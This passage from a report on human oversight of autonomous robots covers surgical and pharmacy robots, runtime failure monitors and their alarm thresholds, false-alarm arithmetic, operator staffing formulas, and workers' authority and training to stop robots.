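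Both models learned from recordings of people operating on tissue from 34 pigs, including moments when the operators corrected themselves. A robot trained only on perfect operations has no examples of what to do after a clip slips. *ImitateCholec*, a public dataset for the same stage of surgery, also includes deliberately recorded recoveries from errors.

According to ZME Science, SRT-H corrected itself about six times per operation, or roughly once every three steps. It therefore made errors regularly and succeeded because it recovered from them. In a preliminary comparison, it was about 41 per cent slower than an expert surgeon. The robot paused while people loaded clips and changed its tools, although ZME Science credits the robot with changing tools itself.

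Eight successes are too few to show that a robot is safe. A robot that failed in 31 per cent of operations would still have a 5 per cent chance of succeeding eight times in a row. The tissue also didn't bleed or move with a patient's breathing, and bleeding or movement could hide an error or leave less time to correct it.

The first model was right 95 per cent of the time about whether the robot needed a correction. At 20 judgements a minute, it would make about one error a minute. Most of these errors would probably do no harm, because another judgement follows three seconds later. But the 95 per cent figure doesn't separate misses from false alarms. If the robot needed correcting in only 5 per cent of the pictures, a model that never signalled a correction would also be right 95 per cent of the time. When a correction was needed, the first model chose the right kind only 70 per cent of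 the time.

Axel Krieger, one of the researchers, told Science Friday that a surgeon would supervise such a robot and could always stop it and take over. The experiment did not test takeovers, because nobody needed to take over in any of the eight operations.

In most later work, the robot assists a surgeon who is still operating. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) evaluated a robot that holds the thread while the surgeon sews, and concluded that this kind of help is feasible. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* paired one surgeon with an autonomous assistant and with human assistants of varying skill in simulated operations. A surgeon who is still operating has a reason to keep watching the work, and would probably notice a badly held thread or a slipping liver quickly because it gets in the way.

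More humanlike robots are not necessarily more autonomous. The American College of Surgeons' *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery* (July 2026) reported that humanoid robots had removed a gallbladder from a live pig. People controlled the robots remotely throughout, which puts them at Level 0 autonomy.

### What a watching surgeon would need

A surgeon supervising a robot like SRT-H would have to notice errors that its software missed. At today's consoles, surgeons can compare an instrument's movement with their own hand movements. A supervisor can make a similar comparison only if the robot shows what it is about to do. SRT-H already produces its next instruction in words, which a screen could display before the arm moves. But an instruction to clip the left tube would look correct even if the robot had mistaken another structure for that tube, so the surgeon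 would also need to see the robot's target marked on the camera image.

Even with this information, a person could not stop every error. In the earlier example, a person would have only half a second to respond when an instrument slipped towards a blood vessel. A surgeon is more likely to prevent harm by checking before an irreversible step. SRT-H has to pause before it cuts so that someone can replace the clip applier with the cutter. The surgeon could inspect the clips during that pause and keep the cutter off the robot until they are satisfied.

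The surgeon also needs time to take control, as the bolting operator did. The surgeon's hands have to match the position of the instruments before they start controlling them, or the instruments could jump. The surgeon would also need to know which instrument is holding tissue, how many clips are in place and which step the robot was performing when it stopped.

Some researchers want the robot to give the surgeon more control when its software has low confidence. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a review, describes systems that blend the surgeon's commands with the robot's according to that confidence. This would keep the surgeon involved in difficult moments and let them take over gradually. It would not help when the software has high confidence but is wrong, as might happen if it mistook one tube for another.

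The surgeon would still need a bedside team and enough recent practice to finish the operation by hand. *When seconds matter*, a review of emergencies in robotic surgery, recommends setting out backup instruments beforehand, briefing the team on what could go wrong and practising the switch to manual surgery. A hospital that bought an autonomous robot to reduce staffing could still need most of its staff in case the robot fails.

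### When the observer is a pharmacist or a patient

Different people watch medical robots outside the operating theatre. *On Healthcare Robots* (Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch, 2021) includes robots that dispense medicines in its classification. If someone loads 50-milligram tablets into a slot meant for 5-milligram tablets, the robot will move perfectly and pick from the correct slot, but it will give every patient on that medicine ten times the intended dose.

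Stopping a pharmacy robot is safe, and there may be hours before anyone takes a tablet, but the error is hard to notice. A pharmacist who checks only that the robot picked from the right slot will not see that the tablets are wrong, just as a surgeon who trusts the navigation screen misses a registration error. The pharmacist has to compare the tablets with the original prescription. If the pharmacist misses the error, the last person who could notice it is the patient, who may remember that the tablets used to be a different colour.

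## What helps a person notice an error sooner?

A patient may notice a pharmacy robot's mistake because the tablets are a different colour from usual, which is a cue that nobody designed. Engineers can also add cues deliberately. Some show more of what the robot is doing or about to do, while alarms and requests for help signal when to look. A good cue either helps a person notice an error faster or reveals the error earlier, which leaves more time to respond (a longer time budget).

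More cues do not always help. Senaratne, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams*, interviewed 16 people who regularly work with robots. They reject the common assumption that an operator should know everything at all times. When a capable robot works in easy surroundings, its operator can know very little without harming the work, and extra information may only overload them.

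### Showing the robot's next movement

A screen can show the robot's planned path, a projector can mark it on the floor, and augmented reality glasses can show a transparent copy of the arm moving ahead of the real one. The person can then object to the plan before the robot carries it out.

In the earlier example, the operator needed 3.7 seconds to stop a fast-moving arm but had only two seconds before it hit a pipe. If a display shows the wrong path three seconds before the arm visibly leaves its course, the operator has five seconds and can prevent the collision.

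The operator gains this time only if they look at the plan and recognise that it is wrong. The screen in the tunnel experiment showed the robot's planned path, yet only a few participants recognised the wasteful detour. It is easier to reject a path that runs through a pipe than a plan to explore the wrong tunnel, which looks like any other plan. If the robot's estimate of its own position is wrong, the display will repeat the error and the path will look correct, just as the drill did on the surgeon's screen after the markers moved.

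Some robots that learn from examples plan only a short time ahead. SRT-H, the experimental gallbladder robot, produced about two seconds of movement at a time, so a display of its planned path could give little more than two seconds' warning.

### Showing the robot's state and confidence

A state display shows what the robot is holding, which step it has reached and whether its motors are on. This helps someone who has to take over, and it could keep a worker from mistaking a waiting robot for one that is switched off. But a display doesn't ensure that anyone looks at it. The bolting operator had one and still missed the arm colliding with itself.

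A confidence display shows a number for how confident the robot is in each result, so that a person can concentrate on the doubtful ones. Suppose a robot identifies 1,000 parts and gets 40 wrong. It reports low confidence for 100 parts, including 30 of those it got wrong. A worker who checks only these 100 can find 30 of the 40 errors by checking a tenth of the parts. The other ten errors are harder to find, because they are scattered among the 900 parts that the display marked as reliable. If the robot reports the same confidence whether it is right or wrong, the display doesn't help the worker find errors.

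A fluent explanation may also persuade a worker without giving them anything to check. For example, a robot might report that it rejected a weld because of a crack near the left edge. If it marks the crack on a picture of the weld, the worker can check the claim.

Designers therefore can't assume that people will catch more errors with a display they trust more. In an experiment on robots that ask for help, described below, one method of asking led to clearly better results than another, but participants' trust in the robot did not differ significantly. Confidence scores and explanations should help people detect errors when they point to evidence that can prove the robot wrong. Without such evidence, they are more likely to affect only trust.

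### Restoring touch and sound

People who operate a robot from a distance can't feel the resistance of a jammed bolt or hear a straining motor. A hand control can restore touch by pushing back with a force that matches the force on the robot's tool, as the stylus in the bolting test did. Speakers can play sound from the site, or a tone that rises with the load on a motor.

People can respond faster to touch than to sight. In Fukaya's experiment, people who felt the robot move responded about a tenth of a second sooner than those who had to see it. In that time, an arm at the usual teaching speed travels just over 2 centimetres. Surgeons may benefit more, because they could feel how hard they are pulling on tissue.

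Touch reveals only errors that change the force on the tool. A surgeon cutting the wrong tube may feel nothing unusual. Over a slow connection, the operator also feels contact late, after pushing farther, and may then overcorrect.

Sound is less dependable. Fukaya's participants often missed the sound of a small robot starting, and factory noise could drown out a louder robot. An artificial tone is easier to hear, but people may stop noticing it if it changes constantly during normal work.

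### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a robot performs a task 100,000 times and makes an error in 100 of these runs. Monitoring software catches 95 per cent of the errors and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the good runs.

| | Runs with an error | Good runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms (4.5 per cent) are real. There are 999 good runs for every bad one, so false alarms on even a small share of the good runs far outnumber the errors.

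People tend to respond less often, and more slowly, to an alarm that is usually false. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. The worker in this example gets 21 false alarms for every real one. If they ignore half of the alarms at random, they will catch about 48 of the 100 errors, even though the software flagged 95.

Whether the worker should answer every alarm depends on how serious the errors are. At a minute per check, answering every alarm takes about 35 hours, or 22 minutes for each error found. That is a good use of time if an error could injure someone, but not if it only spoils a part worth a few cents. Answering the alarms is still far more efficient than checking all 100,000 runs, which would take 1,667 hours.

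Raising the software's threshold reduces false alarms but usually causes more errors to be missed, as also happens when a person raises their own threshold. If engineers could improve the software so that it flagged only 0.1 per cent of good runs and still caught 95 errors, about half of its alarms would be real.

**Ranking** helps when there are more alarms than anyone can check. Suppose a worker has time for 200 checks. If they pick alarms at random, they will find about nine errors. If the software sorts the alarms by how abnormal each run looked, and the top 200 include 80 real errors, they will find those 80. Ranking only works when the alarms can be checked later, so it suits a list of possible cracks but not a robot arm already moving towards someone.

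**Attaching evidence** to an alarm, such as the picture or video clip that triggered it, makes the alarm faster to check. If each check then takes ten seconds instead of a minute, the worker can answer all 2,093 alarms in under six hours. The evidence has to show enough of the surroundings, because a shadow can look like a crack in a tightly cropped picture.

In *Automated Procedural Error Detection in Human-Robot Collaborative Assembly Using Vision-Based Template Matching*, Nassiuma, Hubbard and Goh (2025) recommend that factories use software to flag doubtful assemblies and show a person the relevant video frames. They filmed people and a robot building LEGO structures together, and compared a camera program with a human reviewer. The program found every assembly built in the wrong order, while the reviewer found 77 per cent. The reviewer found more of the wrongly placed pieces, 88 per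 cent compared with the program's 63 per cent.

These results suggest that software and people can each catch errors the other misses, but the evidence is weak. The overall difference was not statistically significant. The only reviewer also supplied the judgements that the researchers treated as correct, so it is unclear what the reviewer's own score measures.

### How a runtime monitor sets its threshold

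A runtime monitor is software that watches a robot while it works and flags likely failures. Engineers can write simple rules for a conventional robot, such as raising an alarm if a screw reaches full torque too early. This is harder for a robot that learned its movements from examples, because nobody can list all the ways it might fail. Many monitors for these robots therefore compare each new run with successful ones.

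1. Engineers record successful runs that they did not use to train the monitor.
2. The monitor scores every moment of each run, with a higher score for behaviour that looks more like failure. The engineers keep each run's highest score.
3. They sort these scores and set a threshold that most of the successful runs stay below.
4. When the robot is working, the monitor flags a run as soon as its score passes the threshold.

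Statisticians call this way of choosing the threshold conformal prediction. If n is the number of successful runs and α is the share of false alarms the engineers will accept, they sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the score in position

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to a surgical robot. With 19 successful runs and an accepted false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, k is 19, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores. A twentieth successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the threshold and causing a false alarm.

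Engineers need data from at least 99 successful runs to achieve a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and from at least 999 to achieve 0.1 per cent.

Using each run's highest score also prevents false alarms from building up during a run. If a monitor made 100 independent judgements per run and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of normal moments, it would flag nearly 10 per cent of good runs.

Researchers set the alarm threshold in different ways. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) sets it so that about 90 per cent of successful runs stay below it. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses a threshold that changes during the task. It leaves out the correction for small samples, so its false-alarm rate is only approximate.

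### What the threshold guarantees

The method limits false alarms on runs that resemble the recorded ones, but it doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch failures. A monitor that scored every run at random would meet a 5 per cent limit on false alarms but catch only about 5 per cent of failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds that no calibration can guarantee detection without failure data or assumptions about what failures look like. The false-alarm limit also holds only on average across possible sets of recorded runs, so a factory with an unrepresentative set may get more false alarms than it planned for.

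The limit also becomes less reliable as conditions change. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) developed a monitor for two-armed robots that handle cables in data centres, described in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*. They warn that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in the surroundings or in how operators behave can make the limit wrong. Engineers therefore have to record new runs and recalibrate it from time to time.

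### How well these monitors work

*SAFE* (2025) introduces a monitor for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A small neural network uses the model's internal values to estimate how likely the run is to fail. It learns from successful and failed runs and adds less than a millisecond of computing time per step.

The researchers tested the monitor on a real arm with 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer and putting a lid on a pot. They left three tasks out of the training to see how it handled unfamiliar work. Given one failed and one successful run from unfamiliar tasks, the monitor scored the failed run higher at most 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In simulation, the average was 78 per cent. In three of five sets of tests on unfamiliar tasks, the monitor raised more false alarms than its setting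 allowed.

FAIL-Detect flags robot failures but learns only from successful runs, which are easier to collect. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), Xu, Nguyen and colleagues tested it on four simulated tasks and on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. Its balanced accuracy was about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on the real robot. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures it flagged and the share of successes it did not flag. These figures use whichever scoring method worked best in each test, so a factory that had to choose one in advance might get worse results.

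On the real robot, some versions of the monitor flagged most runs as failures, including successful ones, after small changes to the conditions. The researchers crumpled the towel and put a spatula beside it, or gave the robot a green towel when it had only seen white and grey ones, and they kept the thresholds from the original conditions. Xu and colleagues note that many of the successful runs were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable.

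In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested the SAFE method with new objects, clutter, different lighting and reworded instructions. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a monitor for catching failures and raising few false alarms. With one model on a real robot, SAFE scored 0.41, while flagging every run would have scored 0.73. Adding deliberately altered runs to the training and calibration data raised SAFE's score to 0.54, still worse than flagging every run. SAFE's scores are averages over nine thresholds, some of them poor choices, so a well-chosen threshold could do better. With a second model, adding the altered runs raised the score from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for flagging every run.

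Huang and colleagues report much better results in surgery. Their monitor learns how the camera picture should change when the robot receives a command, and raises an alarm when the picture changes differently. They tested it on four tasks, two in simulation and two on a research version of the da Vinci robot. It caught 95.6 per cent of failures and falsely flagged 2.5 per cent of successful runs. When they trained it four times from different starting points, it caught an average of 93.4 per cent of failures and falsely flagged an average of 4.7 per cent of successful runs. The researchers deliberately caused 230 of the 320 failures, for example by making the gripper open or freezing the camera, and unplanned failures may be less obvious.

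Even this monitor took an average of 0.98 seconds to raise an alarm after a failure began. That is too late to stop the instrument in the earlier example, which would reach a blood vessel in half a second. The monitor would be more useful for pausing the robot before its next cut.

### When a correct alarm is not worth acting on

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) calculated whether acting on a monitor's alarms saves more than it costs. They used simulated robot arms, and in one version an alarm stopped the arm and required someone to reset the task. They assumed a reset costs ten times as much as a typical successful run.

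In one set of tests, 13.7 per cent of runs failed. A monitor that raised the alarm when the arm had stopped making progress caught 88 per cent of these failures. It also flagged 7.25 per cent of the successful runs, although the researchers had aimed for 5. Out of 1,000 runs, the costs and savings are roughly as follows:

| | Number of runs | Effect of each alarm | Total, in resets |
|---|---|---|---|
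| Failures stopped early | 121 | Saves 0.09 resets of running time | 11 saved |
| Successful runs stopped needlessly | 63 | Costs 1.24 resets, including a new attempt | 78 lost |

The monitor would break even only if it wrongly flagged no more than about 1 per cent of successful runs. Even if it recognised every failure at the start, the limit would be only 2.0 to 3.3 per cent. The researchers' version of SAFE had a target of 5 per cent but flagged 26.5 per cent on unfamiliar tasks.

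The monitor also raised its alarms late, after an average of 133 of the 220 steps allowed. In most failed runs, there was no recorded point from which the robot had a good chance of succeeding if it simply continued. Adding a short recovery routine, in which the arm paused, let go if necessary and backed away, gave it a chance in 34 of 66 failures. The last opportunity typically came around step 64, long before the average alarm.

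These calculations leave out physical damage because every simulated failure was a robot running out of time. If each correct alarm also prevented damage equivalent to one reset, the monitor would save the equivalent of another 121 resets per 1,000 runs and would be well worth using. Triggering the recovery routine instead of a full reset cut the extra overhead to between a third and a thirteenth of its previous level, though the monitors still showed no clear saving in the main tests. A person who can check a picture before stopping the robot may also avoid many needless resets, if there is time.

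High scores for detecting failures can be misleading too. In these simulations, failed runs always lasted until the time limit. A program that only counted steps could therefore separate them perfectly from successful runs, but it would have been useless for stopping a failure early.

### Robots that ask for help

A request for help is an alarm in which the robot's software also estimates whether a person is likely to be useful. The estimate is important because people can make things worse, as some participants did in the tunnel experiment. Most participants in that experiment preferred the robot to ask for help.

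Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, used data from that experiment to train a robot to decide when to ask for help. The software learned to estimate how much new ground the robot would cover alone and with help. The robot mostly asked when it was unlikely to get far alone, especially if help looked promising.

Twenty people, mostly novices, then supervised a real four-legged robot exploring outdoors. They also had to check pictures of objects it had found, so they couldn't watch it all the time. Each person did three ten-minute sessions: one without requests, one with requests from a fixed rule, and one with requests from the learned software. The fixed rule made the robot ask when it had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or mapped nothing new for 10 seconds.

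| Average per session | No requests | Fixed rule | Learned requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Number of requests | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Requests that led to useful help | None | 47% | 63% |
| Time from request to recovery | None | 14.0 seconds | 11.0 seconds |
| Workload score out of 100 | 52 | 44 | 39 |

The robot explored 14 per cent more ground with learned requests than with the fixed rule, and interrupted people less. The difference in recovery time was not statistically significant, and the share of useful requests may overstate the learned software's advantage. A request counted as useful only if the robot made progress before its next one, and a robot that asks less often has more time to make progress. The area explored is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how often the robot asked.

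Participants found requests most helpful when they were busy with the pictures, and some said they no longer had to watch the robot constantly. Requests are meant to allow this, but people who look only when they receive one are less likely to notice an error that the robot's software failed to detect.

### Signals from the person's eyes and brain

An eye tracker can show whether a supervisor has looked at the robot recently, and software can sound an alert if they haven't. Senaratne and colleagues describe earlier work that linked eye movements to the delay between a robot needing help and its operator noticing. A system might use that link to predict when an operator will be slow to notice.

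However, people can look at an error without noticing it. An eye tracker would probably have recorded everyone in the circuit board experiment as attentive, including the people who overlooked defects the robot missed. It could still help when supervisors look away, as Lin and colleagues' participants often did.

When someone sees an error, their brain produces a characteristic electrical response within about half a second, which electrodes on the scalp can detect. Software could use this response to pause the robot before the person reaches for a button.

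Software that detects a person's response to an error can't help if the person hasn't noticed the error, because there is no response to detect. The time saved may also be small, since practised people with a hand on the button can react in about a third of a second. The signal is faint, so false alarms are also a problem. Suppose an arm makes 1,000 movements, ten of them wrong, and the supervisor notices eight. If the software detects 80 per cent of the supervisor's responses and wrongly reports one after 10 per cent of normal movements, it will pause the arm for about six errors and 99 normal movements.

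### Which features suit which field

In **inspection**, a robot stuck in a tunnel can usually wait for a person to answer its request for help, but a drone with a low battery cannot wait and also needs an automatic response. For findings, ranked alarms with pictures attached make good use of an engineer's time, though someone still has to check a sample of the unmarked pictures.

**Manufacturing** suits runtime monitors because robots repeat the same task and engineers can record many successful runs. The monitor has to be recalibrated when the factory changes the lighting, the parts or the gripper. If there is time, an alarm should pause the arm between steps and show the worker a picture, so that a false alarm causes a delay of seconds instead of a full reset. Displays of the planned path are most useful to people who share the robot's workspace.

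In **healthcare**, cues help most when they arrive before an irreversible step. For example, a mark on the camera image can show a surgeon what the robot is about to cut. Restoring the sense of touch can help surgeons who control the instruments directly. Alarms have to be rare, because a patient may be bleeding while the surgeon checks one. In a pharmacy, where there is more time, a robot could photograph the tablets and display them beside a reference picture of the prescribed medicine.

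## What gives a person real power to intervene?

Better cues help people notice a robot's errors, but staffing, authority and practice also affect whether they can act on what they notice. For example, a photograph of the wrong tablets helps a pharmacist only if they have time to look at it, can stop the robot, and won't get into trouble for delaying the ward's medicines.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person can reliably reduce a system's risks only if they meet four conditions:

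- **Causal power:** they can change what the system does or what effects it has. A broken stop button gives them only the appearance of power.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the situation, including which action would help and what else it would do.
- **Self-control:** they can choose an action and carry it out. Someone who is exhausted may lack this, and so may someone whose job is so dull that their mind inevitably wanders.
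- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk, and no conflicting interest gets in the way.

Here is how each condition could fail for a supervisor in each field.

| | Pilot watching ten inspection drones | Worker looking after five robot cells | Surgeon watching a robot cut bone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Can steer only one drone at a time | Can stop a cell but needs permission to stop the whole line | Can stop a cut but not reverse it |
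| Epistemic access | Sees one camera picture at a time | Can't see inside a weld | Sees a plan that may be in the wrong place |
| Self-control | Loses concentration after two quiet hours | Keeps getting called to other cells | Is tired after a long day of operations |
| Fitting intentions | Has promised the client a finished survey today | Earns a bonus for output | Persuaded the hospital to buy the robot |

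A manufacturer can supply the stop button and the display, as Article 14 of the AI Act requires, but the employer sets shift lengths and bonuses. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from doing oversight work badly, but suggests that making the work motivating and satisfying could make good intentions more likely.

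The four conditions are a useful checklist, but they come from a conceptual argument, not an experiment. Sterz and colleagues leave open how much power or knowledge is enough because that depends on the job.

### How many robots can one person look after?

A common formula for staffing comes from research on controlling several robots at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the result "fan-out":

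robots per person = time a robot runs alone / time each intervention takes + 1

If a robot runs alone for 30 minutes and each intervention takes 3 minutes, one person can supervise 11 robots. While the first robot works alone, the person spends 3 minutes on each of the other ten, then returns to the first just as it needs help again.

This schedule keeps the person busy every minute. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Each robot in the example needs 3 minutes out of every 33, so a person can look after at most seven and stay below 70 per cent.

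Several robots can also need help at once. If seven robots need help at random times, there is about a 44 per cent chance that when one calls, at least one of the other six already needs attention. With 11 robots, the chance is about 61 per cent. The real figures would be higher, because a robot still needs help while it waits in a queue.

Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to the formula:

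robots per person = time alone / (intervention time + waiting time) + 1

Waiting time includes both the queue and any delay before the person realises that something is wrong. The time a person needs to regain an overview of a robot's situation counts as part of the intervention. With some invented but plausible delays, the answer falls quickly:

| What the calculation includes | Total minutes | Robots per person |
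|---|---|---|
| Helping the robot | 3 | 11 |
| Also 1 minute to regain an overview | 4 | 8.5 |
| Also an average of 2 minutes in the queue | 6 | 6 |
| Also an average of 4 minutes before the person notices | 10 | 4 |

Cummings and Mitchell tested their version with a simulation in which one person supervised four military drones. Including waiting time lowered the predicted number of drones per person by up to 67 per cent, mostly because operators didn't realise a drone needed attention. Even with highly automated drones that should have needed a person only for exceptions, the prediction fell by 36 per cent. Cummings and Mitchell still regard these lower predictions as upper limits.

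Errors that a robot doesn't report are harder to include in the formula. Suppose a robot makes an error every 15 minutes but calls for help with only half of its errors. Its records show 30 minutes between calls, which gives 11 robots per person. If the person has to correct every error, the correct interval is 15 minutes, which gives six robots, without counting the time spent looking for unreported errors. For robots that never call for help, the formula sets no limit on how many one person can supervise, no matter how many errors they make.

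How long a robot runs alone also depends on the person supervising it. Olsen and Goodrich found that people often saw a robot heading for a dead end and stepped in before the robot detected a problem. Someone who distrusts the robot will step in even sooner. A company can also make this time look better by slowing its robots down, because slower robots take longer to reach the next obstacle.

Some commercial estimates are far higher. In *Humans Are Needed in the Robotic Loop*, published in Communications of the ACM, the head of Cognicept, a company that remotely rescued stuck hotel delivery robots, estimated that it takes 300 to 500 robots to keep one person fully occupied. If each rescue took 3 minutes, each robot would have to run alone for 15 to 25 hours between rescues. That is possible for a robot that can wait safely in a corridor, but the estimate comes from someone selling the service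 and is little help in estimating how many drones a pilot can watch.

*Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robots learning to handle objects such as a test tube and a brush would occupy one person for an average of 8.5 to 30.8 per cent of the time, depending on the task. The estimate is based on times measured with one robot. The paper acknowledges that these averages do not limit how many alerts could occur at once or how long the waits could be.

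### Experiments with several robots

In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) asked six experienced drone pilots to supervise simulated drones inspecting five buildings. The pilots wore headsets that showed a miniature 3D model of the site, and could steer one drone at a time or change its route. The researchers paused each seven-minute flight three times to ask questions such as how many drones had stopped and why.

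| Average | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' status, out of 1 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of the mission's progress, out of 1 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload, out of 10 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

When pilots supervised ten drones instead of five, they knew much less about which ones were in trouble, but each drone covered almost as many points. A manager who looked only at output would conclude that one person could supervise ten drones as well as five.

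Overload may not be the only reason output per drone was lower with 15 drones. Together, the drones covered about 480 of the 532 points, so they were running out of work. Olsen and Goodrich warn about this problem, which they call task saturation.

With five drones, the pilots had time to improve the routes. With 15, they mostly responded to alerts and left the rest to the software, which makes it easier to miss errors that don't trigger an alert. One licensed pilot was comfortable with five and said they would fly 15 only in a simulator.

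The staffing formula gave 10.6 drones per pilot. Xu and colleagues call this an upper bound and consider 5 to 10 more realistic, since real flights have delays and poorer pictures. Even that range is rough because the study had only six pilots.

Other work gives different numbers. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that in earlier user studies by Olsen and Wood, adding robots beyond about eight brought little benefit in a simulated search task. Olsen and Wood thought the limit depended heavily on the task. *Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Wickens, Gosakan and colleagues, 2013) describes a model in which each extra vehicle adds less to total output, which eventually falls. A company therefore needs to test its own robots and tasks before it decides how many robots to use.

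### When intervening makes things worse

Giving people more opportunities to intervene doesn't necessarily improve results, because they can interrupt a robot that was doing well. Some participants in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* probably did this.

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people correcting a simulated robot while it learned three handling tasks. People tended to step in after the robot had made no progress for a while, rather than after a single bad movement. An AI model trained on the same tasks scored the corrections lower than its own actions and lower than human demonstrations, and the corrections didn't consistently bring the robot closer to success. However, the scores may undervalue some corrections that could work, such as grasping an object from the left when the model had learned to grasp it from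 the right.

Intervention appears harmful in *Should we get involved?* (Bolarinwa, Giuliani and Bremner, 2025) largely because of the study's assumptions. The study simulated teams of 4 to 10 robots doing nuclear clean-up work, with software playing the human operator. "Intervention" meant taking a robot away for a different job, which automatically made its current task fail. "Collaboration" meant that the operator took over a robot's task, which the researchers assumed made the task only a third as difficult.

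Under central control, a team of four robots completed an average of 5.9 out of 7 jobs without human intervention and 3.9 with it. A team of ten completed 6.5 without intervention and 6.2 with it. The simulation shows that a larger team's output falls less when someone takes a robot away, but it can't show whether real people help or hinder robots.

If the robot can wait safely, pausing it to look is often better than taking control immediately, because a needless pause wastes some time but a bad correction can add a new error.

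### Who is allowed to stop the work?

A person may have a working stop control but no authority to use it. At Toyota, an assembly-line worker who sees a problem can pull a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops if they can't solve it before the car reaches the end of the workstation. A drone pilot can usually land without asking anyone. In an operating theatre, the surgeon normally decides whether to stop, even when the assistant at the bedside has the better view.

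People with the authority to intervene may still hesitate because a needless stop costs money. Suppose stopping a production line costs €500 and the fault, if it is real, would cause €20,000 of damage. Stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real fault is above 2.5 per cent. A worker who stops the line each time the chance is 5 per cent saves the company money, even though 19 out of 20 of those stops will be needless. A manager who counts needless stops would probably tell this worker to stop the line less often.

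For a drone crew, a needless landing may mean a second flight and another day of closed traffic lanes. In surgery, switching to an open operation leaves the patient with a larger wound and a longer recovery. Some reluctance to stop is reasonable there, because stopping also carries risk.

Aviation provides good evidence that authority alone isn't enough. Airlines generally instruct pilots to abandon a landing and circle round if the approach is unstable, for instance too fast or too high. A 2017 Flight Safety Foundation report found that crews did this in only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches, although they had the training, the controls and explicit permission to stop. Most such landings end safely, which may teach pilots that continuing is fine. A robot's supervisor could learn the same lesson from ignoring odd noises that turn out to be harmless.

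Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report each time they overrule a system may also let a doubtful result stand if they can't easily justify their objection. They warn about role conflicts too, where the person responsible for reducing a risk has a conflicting goal. A shift leader faces such a conflict when they have to meet a production target and also decide when to stop the robots.

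Survey data from Eurofound, the EU agency for research on living and working conditions, link working with robots to more intense work and less autonomy. In its case studies, Eurofound attributes such effects to management choices and how work is organised, not to the robots themselves. If that is right, employers can do a good deal to reduce the pressure on workers. They could record needless stops without penalising anyone for them, and ask for an explanation when someone ignores a warning as well as when someone stops the line.

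### Practising for rare failures

If a robot needs a manual takeover once every 2,000 working hours, a full-time supervisor gets to practise about once a year. Simulating one failure a month would add 12 practice sessions a year.

Practising manual control helps, but it may not cover the skills people lose first. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots seldom flew by hand, but their hand-flying skills were mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising instrument failures. Robot operators should therefore practise working out what has gone wrong, as well as steering.

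Simulated failures can give supervisors practice at spotting errors. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people who encounter a system's errors in training can become better at spotting them later, though they note that the benefits of training have been inconsistent across studies. The surgical teams described earlier got faster with drills, but they knew what kind of emergency they were practising for. Supervisors also need to practise with failures they don't expect, including some that trigger no alarm.

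Sharing the task can keep people alert as well as skilled. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy used a flight simulation in which people monitored an automated engine display while doing other tasks. At first, everyone missed many of the automation's failures. Some participants then did the engine task by hand for ten minutes before the automation took over again. Afterwards, they detected significantly more failures than people whose engine task stayed automated.

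A factory could try the same by having a worker guide the robot through a few parts each shift. This reduces output somewhat, and it works only where the manual task is safe and similar to the one the worker would have to take over. Surgeons need simulators instead, because they should not make a less accurate bone cut by hand just to stay in practice.

### Who takes the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. In Elish's comparison, the operator protects the technology and the company behind it by absorbing the blame. Her *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) develops the idea from cases including the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009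 crash of Air France Flight 447.

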